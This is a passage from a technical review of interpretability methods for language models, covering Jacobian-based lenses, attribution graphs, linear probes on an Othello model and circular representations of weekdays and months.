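The first two rows both reproduce the output exactly, but each makes it depend on a different input. Only the ordinary gradient correctly predicts the change in output, but it gives the wrong value for the output itself. Holding a factor fixed can reverse the sign of the predicted change. At x = −2, Swish has a slope of −0.09, but with sigmoid(x) held fixed the slope is 0.12.

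More generally, for any function f and any nonzero input x, multiplying the matrix f(x)x^T/‖x‖² by x gives exactly f(x). So the tiny error confirms that the code correctly carries out an algebraic identity, but we can't conclude from it that the model is close to linear. The detached Jacobian is still more informative than this arbitrary matrix, because it uses the model's own weights and shows how much each token contributes once we fix the gates and attention weights.

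Golden agrees that the map is accurate only at the input where we compute it, and says it would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden thinks this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and there is no obvious need to study embeddings between them. But replacing one token with another is a large change, and it is the kind we usually want to explain.

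Golden also used the detached Jacobian for steering. He computed the matrices at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of a new prompt and mixed the result into the model's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. But the paper gives only three examples, and the matrices Golden examines have very low rank, so their outputs lie close to a few fixed directions regardless of the prompt. The intervention may therefore work much like adding an ordinary steering vector.

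### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder instead of taking the tangent of an MLP. This network approximates the outputs of all the model's MLPs using a small number of active features. Each feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream at one layer. If the result is above a threshold, the feature writes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones along its decoder vectors; otherwise it writes nothing.

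If we fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors, every step from one feature's output to the input of the next is linear. To find the effect of one feature on a later one, we pull the later feature's encoder vector back to each layer the earlier feature writes to and take its dot product with the earlier feature's decoder vector for that layer. We then add the results and multiply by the earlier feature's activation. This is the same pullback as in observable propagation, except that it starts from a feature instead of an observable and includes all paths through attention heads at once. These effects are the edge weights of an attribution graph, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

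The threshold is still nonlinear. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and two earlier features each contribute 1.5, so its activation is 3. Removing one contribution leaves 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. The edges correctly divide up the activation on this prompt, but subtracting one of them would incorrectly predict 1.5.

The transcoder is also an approximation. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the error was 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced the research model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of each MLP output as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs.

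Error nodes can hide a large part of the computation. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens and the rest from error nodes. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling the spelling. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This is true by construction, as it is for Golden's map, so Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features and measuring the effects.

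In one test, the researchers switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify which connections matter. However, the test used absolute values, so it didn't check whether the graphs correctly predict an increase or a decrease. The researchers also kept attention weights fixed, so neither the graph influences nor the measured effects include changes through the QK circuit. They point out that these interventions are almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the connection is linear by design. The real test is whether effects that pass through several features match the graph's predictions.

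For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This fits the graph well. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 would give an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91.

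In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations in the original model and in the version with fixed attention and divisors, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, so nearly all of the disagreement there comes from direction, not size. The errors grew from layer to layer, and many layers later the predicted sizes could be badly wrong even where the directions were still related. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors are responsible, because fixed divisors no longer rescale an activation when a change makes it longer.

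## Can one linear map replace many layers across inputs?

A tangent or a detached Jacobian is specific to one prompt. Researchers have also looked for a single matrix per layer that can replace all the later layers on every prompt. A task would then have one feature vector at each layer, without anyone having to choose a path or a prompt. The later layers aren't linear, so the matrix can only approximate them, and what it misses depends on how we choose it.

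### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest choice is the identity matrix, which treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. This gives nostalgebraist's logit lens from 2020, which uses a token's row of W_U as its feature vector at every layer. It works fairly well in late layers, where the model has little left to add to the residual stream, but less well in earlier ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one prompt for GPT-Neo-2.7B, its readings made no sense before layer 21.

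The same paper introduced the tuned lens, which uses a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, both trained to predict the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output much better than the logit lens, but because it is trained only to predict well, it can learn to guess an output the model hasn't computed yet. For example, on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model and mostly missed the intermediate step, "Mars". In the first third of the model, its matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

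### Maps for one relation

A map may be more accurate if it only has to cover one kind of question. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument". Let s be the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation at the end of "Miles Davis plays the". They approximated the computation between them as

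o ≈ βWs + b,

where W is the average of the Jacobians ∂o/∂s from eight examples of the relation, and b is the average of the matching constants. An observable n for the answers, such as "trumpet" minus "guitar", then has the feature vector βW^T W_U^T n at the subject.

The factor β is greater than 1 because the averaged Jacobian predicted changes that were too small. Hernandez and colleagues point to normalisation as a reason. Saturated MLPs could have the same effect, since their gradients understate large changes.

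They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for more than 60% of subjects. The success rate was over 80% for the largest city in a country and under 30% for the constellation a star belongs to. For the CEO of a company, none of the linear methods they tried exceeded 6%. A linear regression trained on the same eight examples did worse than the averaged Jacobian. This makes sense, because eight pairs of activations provide little information about a matrix with millions of entries, while each Jacobian describes the response to every possible small change in the input activation.

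Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that such maps work best for facts that come up often in training. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data. They then used each map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with the number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. The edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J or 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, success depended on this count regardless of when in training the model reached it.

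Models also recall frequent facts more accurately, and Merullo and colleagues compared existing models instead of training new ones with altered fact frequencies, so we can't tell whether repetition itself makes the computation more linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists rare relations such as company and CEO under "representation not found". That label is suitably cautious, because another method might find a linear map where an average of eight Jacobians fails.

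### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It averages Jacobians as Hernandez and colleagues did, but over general text instead of examples of one relation. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′. The average covers every source position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

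To read an activation h, we multiply it by J, apply the final normalisation and W_U, and look at the tokens with the highest scores. The J-lens vector for a token is its row of W_U J. With e_i as the observable for token i alone, this row is

(W_U J)^T e_i = J^T W_U^T e_i,

so it is the pullback of the token's logit, first through W_U and then through J. An observable n has the lens vector J^T W_U^T n.

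These formulas leave out the final normalisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) multiplies the linear parts of that normalisation into W_U before pulling back. The remaining division doesn't change the order of the readings.

Averaging the Jacobians and then pulling the observable back through the average gives the same result as pulling it back through each Jacobian and averaging the results. Suppose "she" minus "he" has the coefficients (1, −2) on the final activation, and we average over two prompts.

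| | Rows of the Jacobian | Pullback of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Prompt B | (1, 3) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Average | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Raising the second entry of the activation makes "she" less likely relative to "he" in prompt A and more likely in prompt B. The averaged vector gives this entry no weight, which is correct on average but wrong for both prompts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* argues for such a vector on the grounds that, among small displacements of a given length, the one along it raises the logit the most on average across contexts. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the dot product with a lens vector as measuring how strongly the current activation will promote a token, but the example shows that this description is too strong for any single prompt.

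### One path or all paths?

The J-lens is closely related to Algorithm 1 of observable propagation, which pulls an observable back along one chosen path. We can see this in an attention-only model with one layer remaining, if we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore normalisation. The derivative of the final activation at t′ with respect to the activation at t is then the sum over heads of a_t′t W_OV, where a_t′t is the weight the head at t′ gives to t. If t′ = t, we also add the identity matrix I.

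Now add up these derivatives over all pairs of positions in a prompt with T tokens. At each t′, a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head contributes T·W_OV in total, however it distributes its attention. The identity also appears T times. Up to a constant factor, J is therefore I plus the sum of all the OV matrices, and the lens vector is

J^T W_U^T n = W_U^T n + Σ (W_U W_OV)^T n.

Each term in the sum is the feature vector that Algorithm 1 computes for one head. With more layers, the same argument gives an equally weighted sum of the feature vectors for all paths.

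For instance, the toy model used earlier to explain Algorithm 1 had two heads in a row. Its feature vectors were (2, 0) for the path that skips both heads, (2, 0) for the earlier head alone, (0, 2) for the later head alone and (2, 2) for the path through both. The lens vector is their sum, (6, 4). A reader can't tell from this sum that only paths through the later head contribute to the second entry. If the later head attends to other tokens on some prompt, the last two vectors no longer contribute, and the correct vector for that prompt is (4, 0).

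| | Algorithm 1 | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | One, which the researcher chooses | All paths to the same and later positions |
| Attention weights | Fixed, and kept outside the vector | Averaged, including how they respond to changes |
| MLPs | Gradient at a chosen point | Gradients averaged over prompts |
| Data | A few prompts for choosing the path | 1,000 prompts |
| Accuracy on one prompt | Exact for attention-only paths, given the attention weights and divisors | No guarantee |

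In a real model, MLPs, normalisation and changes in attention make J differ from this simple sum. J also depends on which positions we average over. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token, and these heads get less weight if we leave early positions out of the average. Wang and Reid skipped the first 16 positions when they fitted lenses for *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026).

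### Reading and swapping concepts

The J-lens often shows intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the lens vectors of two concepts to test whether the model uses this direction.

A swap writes part of the activation as a combination of two lens vectors and exchanges their coefficients. Suppose the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 1, 5), which equals 2(1, 0, 0) + 1(1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 5). Exchanging the coefficients gives 1(1, 0, 0) + 2(1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 5), or (3, 2, 5). In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

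In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to make it name a different item by swapping three kinds of vector. The first was the pair of lens vectors. The other two were parts of concept vectors, where a concept vector is the average activation for a concept minus the average for other concepts. One part, which they call the J-space component, is a positive combination of 16 lens vectors that approximates the concept vector. The other part is the remainder.

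| Vectors swapped | Target item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. When the researchers kept the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect, so the 5% effect it otherwise had came through the lens directions.

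Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the comparison is less lopsided than it looks. A component with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made the J-space component almost four times as long relative to the remainder. The test shows that the J-space component has a much larger effect than the remainder when both are the same size, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes to the effect of an unscaled concept vector.

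Lens vectors should also do well here, since they are by construction the directions that most increase a token's logit on average. The experiments on intermediate steps are stronger evidence because the output changes to something other than the swapped word. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step gave the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step also worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which makes it unlikely that the vector for "spider" simply contains some of the vector for "8".

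On a similar set of 90 questions, the J-space component of a probe for the intermediate step changed the answer in 61% of cases. The remainder of the probe changed it in 28%, but in 6% when the relevant lens coordinates were held fixed. Lens directions therefore matter most here too, though the remainder has more effect than in the naming task.

Other uses of a concept don't depend on its lens vector. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations as it read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. From this and other evidence, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space resembles the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness describes in the brain. The linear method bears on the narrower claim that some directions have similar enough effects across contexts for one averaged matrix to find them.

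Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lens's readings make no sense and that it can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as "prompt" and "injection". Adding the two lens vectors wouldn't solve this, because the sum would respond to either word without the other. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to find vectors for longer phrases but expect that these methods can be improved.

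Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review the work, and the researcher reproduced several results on Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 prompts. The reviewer finds the lens more useful for forming hypotheses about what a model is computing than for confirming them. Errors in a lens vector probably do more harm when researchers change activations than when they read them. If the vector is slightly off, ablating it removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. Adding even an error-free lens vector to an activation can change other concepts.

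Despite these problems, J-lens vectors worked better in interventions than logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. On questions with an intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the older lenses as largely useless for interventions, but swaps along their directions also changed some answers.

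### Which parts of the average matter?

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the lens on Sonnet 4.5 and got fairly similar results. One version used only the effect on the same position (t′ = t), another used only the effect on later positions, and a third kept attention patterns fixed. Fixing attention could even make the directions more effective in ablations. The lens therefore seems to work about as well without the derivative of the attention weights, which is unreliable for large changes anyway.

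The invited reviewer read the same results differently, noting that the same-position version was only slightly better than the logit lens and attributing most of the improvement to later positions. A plausible reason is that "trumpet" is unlikely to be the next word after "Miles Davis", but the model may well need it later in the sentence.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on Qwen3-8B in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians, mainly those with t′ = t and those involving a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. They then built lenses from different subsets of pairs. In the table, the next-word score is the average number of consecutive final layers where the lens's top token is the actual next token. The concept score counts the layer-position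 combinations where the intended intermediate concept is among the top ten.

| Position pairs in the average | Next-word score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| The 20% with the largest Jacobians | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| All except the same position | 0.63 | 15.0 |

In this model, leaving out the same position hurt concept reading more than leaving out all later ones. This doesn't fit well with the view that later positions contribute most. However, the scores come from a single model with lenses built from 200 examples, and the smaller differences may not replicate. Keeping only the largest Jacobians improved both scores, but the resulting vectors no longer estimate an average effect over all positions.

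For Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough for the lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts, and using 1,000 brought only modest further gains.

### What survives averaging?

The average of several Jacobians can behave unlike any of them. Suppose one prompt's Jacobian multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.1, and another prompt's does the reverse. Each scales one entry ten times as much as the other, but their average multiplies both by 0.55. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this example in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They also computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The singular values of the mean Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches different directions, differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians.

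To work out what the average does pick up, they follow a small displacement v through the model. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, where the lag is the number of tokens between the source and the target. The length of Jv is then a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

- The magnitude a is the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
- The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share of this length that remains after we average Kv over lags within each context.
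- The context coherence ρ_c is the share of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

For example, suppose the response to v always lies along one line, so that a single number describes it.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Context B | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The average size of the four responses is 3. After averaging over lags, the average size is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. Then averaging over contexts gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. The product is 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, the response that J predicts.

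This formula holds for any set of Jacobians because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator before it. It also predicts that the lens favours directions whose effect is large, stays similar from one token to the next, and doesn't depend much on context. Averaging should therefore preserve the topic of a document but tend to cancel information that changes with every word, such as parts of speech. Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and other low-level details. Ostrow and colleagues' analysis suggests that averaging would filter out many such features even if they were important to the model.

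The formula also helps explain why the J-space holds so little of the variance. J depends on how the output responds to changes in an activation, not on how much activations vary. If the output responds only to the first entry, J picks out that entry whether its variance is 1% or 99% of the total. A direction with a small share of the variance can therefore have a large effect on the output, but the small share isn't evidence that the direction has a special role.

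Ostrow and colleagues tested the prediction on two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden variables. They controlled how long each variable persisted, how quickly it rotated and how much its meaning depended on context. The lens generally ranked the variables in the predicted order. The predictions were least accurate for context dependence. The transformers treated a completely context-dependent variable much more consistently than the theory predicted. Ostrow and colleagues haven't tested the theory on large language models. The theory also covers only later positions, whereas the standard lens includes the same position as well.

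Wang and Reid fitted a lens that spans 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. The norm of J divided by √d was 0.46, compared with 1 for the identity matrix, and the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time. By these measures the lens failed, because the Jacobians of different prompts largely cancelled when averaged. Yet for a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens still recovered "Italy". The direction for that concept apparently survived the averaging even though most others didn't.

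Wang and Reid also found a case where a lens lost the concept. Ouro-2.6B passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, and its training makes the activation at the end of each pass readable as a prediction. A lens within one pass carried "Italy" to the end of that pass, but a lens from the second pass to the third did not, even though the activations at both ends contained the concept. The predicted activations matched the actual ones better overall in this case than for Qwen, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a lens works for a particular concept. They conclude that the model turns its activations into predictions at the end of each pass and then re-encodes them nonlinearly, which one averaged matrix can't reproduce.

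### Is the lens a least-squares fit?

Yan and colleagues interpret J as an approximation to a linear regression. If y is the later activation we want to predict from h, the matrix with the smallest average squared error is

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)^(−1).

Stein's lemma implies that if y = f(h) and h is Gaussian, the average Jacobian of f equals W*, even if f is nonlinear.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries take extremely large values. Such values can make the regression slope differ from the average slope. Suppose f(h) = h between −1 and 1 and f stays constant outside this range, like a saturated MLP. If h is Gaussian with variance 1, both slopes are 0.68. If the variance is instead 100 in 1% of cases, the average slope stays at 0.68, but the regression slope drops to 0.38, because the rare large values strongly influence a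 least-squares fit.

Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between W* and the average Jacobian, and they don't claim that activations are exactly Gaussian. The gap depends on the shape of the distribution and on the function f. If f is linear, there is no gap for any distribution. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations both shrink towards the output, and they use this to explain why the lens fails in early layers. The two groups therefore agree on the algebra but disagree about whether the gap is small enough in the middle layers for regression to describe the lens usefully.

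The two matrices can also differ when the Gaussian assumption holds, because the theorem assumes that the later activation depends on h alone, when it also depends on activations at other positions. The Jacobian holds those other activations fixed, while a regression includes the effects of whatever tends to change along with h. Suppose h and c are Gaussian and y = h + c, where c comes from another position and averages 0.5h for a given h. The Jacobian is 1, but the regression slope is 1.5. The regression predicts y better when we observe h, and the Jacobian correctly predicts how y changes if we intervene on h alone.

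## Do models represent concepts as directions?

A pullback exists for any weights, so even an untrained transformer has a feature vector for "she" minus "he" on every path. To find out whether a model stores gender along a direction, we have to look at how its activations change with gender.

Some concepts may have no single direction. Suppose the activations with a concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any functional's readings on each pair add up to zero, so no functional can give both members of one pair higher readings than both members of the other. A small MLP could still detect the concept by checking whether the two entries have the same sign. Algorithm 1 would give us this MLP's gradient at any x_0 we chose, but that gradient couldn't detect the concept across all four activations.

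### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| All features a network uses are directions (strong version) | One feature it uses that isn't a direction |
| Some features are directions (weak version) | Almost nothing could count |
| A linear function of the activation gives the concept | Linear probes fail |
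| The model uses this linear information | Changing it doesn't change the output as expected |

Lee and colleagues found 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and say most rely on the weak version. That version is hard to refute because it covers only "some" features, so its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Positive examples are limited evidence too, since a result for one concept or dataset may not hold for another. For example, one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

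Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition that applies to one specific choice of model, place in the network, feature, data, and error tolerance ε. Let h(x) be the activation for input x, and y(x) the correct value of the feature. The definition has two parts.

- **Formation:** the feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant vector b give E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, where the average is over the chosen data.
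- **Use:** the model uses this representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

A linear probe tests only whether the model forms a linearly readable representation of a concept, which later layers may ignore. A pullback describes how a path would respond to a direction, but the model's activations may never vary along that direction.

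### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The success of a linear probe can depend on the choice of feature, as experiments with the board game Othello show. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any information about the board. Nonlinear probes could recover the colour of each disc from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

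In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same eight-layer model, but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
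| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

On average over a full game, 46% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score about 73%. The linear probes for black and white scored 75%, so they detected very little about colour.

The example with matching signs explains how both linear results can be true. If the first entry is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then a disc is black exactly when the two signs match. The activation therefore determines the disc's colour, but no linear functional can recover it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that "mine" and "yours" are also the more natural labels, because the rules for legal moves depend only on which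 discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent.

At an error tolerance of 5%, "mine or yours" meets Lee and colleagues' condition for formation in most layers, while "black or white" meets it in none. At 40%, both would meet it in every layer, so a claim that a feature has formed needs to include the tolerance.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses the probe directions by adding them to the activations to flip a disc's owner, then checking whether the model's top moves were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When the intervention removed a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions, although they probably aren't all it uses, because from about the middle of the game it sometimes computed the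 legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

Models other than this small network also track the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar board features.

### Days of the week on a circle

New labels may not always turn a feature into a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions at once. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it splits into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A location feature could split into independent latitude and longitude, and a dog breed feature could split into a separate direction for each breed. A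 circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. For example, if a point on the unit circle has first coordinate 1, its second must be 0.

Engels and colleagues grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century.

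They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so it forms the circles but doesn't successfully use them for this task.

Engels and colleagues directly tested whether the two larger models use the circle. They found the plane of the circle with a probe, moved the activation to the point in that plane for a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The activation's two coordinates in the plane therefore carried most of the information about the starting day or month that these tasks needed.

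These circles contradict the strong version of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single dimension, but they are compatible with linear decoding. A matrix W with two rows can recover both coordinates, so a circle can meet Lee and colleagues' condition for formation. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, because each one lies in a plane. They acknowledge that they found few interpretable features of this kind, so we can't tell from their search how common such features are.

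### What does one functional read from a circle?

A functional gives one coordinate of a point on a circle. Suppose a toy model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1 and uses the same seven points as the rows of W_U. The table shows the readings of two feature vectors, one for the "Monday" logit and one for the "Tuesday" logit minus the "Sunday" logit.

| Day | Activation | "Monday" | "Tuesday" minus "Sunday" |
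|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 | 1.52 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 | 0.68 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 | −0.68 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 | −1.52 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | −1.22 |

The first vector is useful for detecting Monday, since only Monday has a reading above 0.8. It also measures how close a day is to Monday, but it doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

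The second vector gives the correct logit difference for every day, yet its highest reading is on Wednesday. A researcher who searched a text for the tokens with the highest readings would probably label it a "Wednesday" feature. Steering with it would also be misleading. If we start at Monday and add a small multiple of the vector, the logit of "Tuesday" rises relative to that of "Sunday", as intended, but if we add more than about 4.4 in the second coordinate, "Wednesday" becomes the top prediction.

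If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, no single steering vector can move every day forward by two. Going from Monday to Wednesday takes a displacement of (−1.22, 0.97), while going from Thursday to Saturday takes (0.68, −1.41). A rotation matrix would work for every starting day, but each number of days would need its own matrix.

### Steering along a curve

If a model arranges concepts along a curve, we could steer the model by following the curve instead of a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, such as "Wednesday", and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's output distributions and measured how well distances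 between activations matched distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, distances along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from one day to the next in order. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any day. We would expect something similar in the toy model, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is close to the centre of the circle, where all seven logits are nearly equal.

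However, layer 28 is close to the output, so the curve there may reflect the model's uncertainty about its answer more than how it represents days while computing it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, therefore steered around the weekday circle in layer 2 of the same model. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 was also smallest around the seven days. Steering in layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

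Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the space between two days represents the time of day. Engels and colleagues had suggested this because "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. In the new test, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts.

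Interventions supported the same conclusion. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but a displacement of the same size along the part of the late-minus-early difference outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, rather than a continuous scale of time. A smooth curve through a few averages isn't enough to show that the points between them represent anything in the model.

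Other curves may be continuous. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place. The counts lie along a rippling one-dimensional curve in a space of a few dimensions. This curve takes up fewer dimensions than a separate direction for every count would, and it makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a short straight line would.

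According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku twists these curves to estimate how far it is from the end of the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar shape in Llama-3.1-8B, where an ideal helix fitted the character counts with an R² of 0.69. Training the model on line breaking raised the R² only to 0.73.

Models also appear to represent colours along curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that hue forms a circle, that lightness adds another dimension, and that steering between points on such curves changes the model's answers smoothly.

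A functional can still work well on a short stretch of a curve, where the curve is almost straight. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a feature can be locally decodable even when the whole representation curves substantially. A feature vector found from a few similar prompts may therefore be accurate for those prompts but fail further along the curve.

### Does the model compute with the circle?

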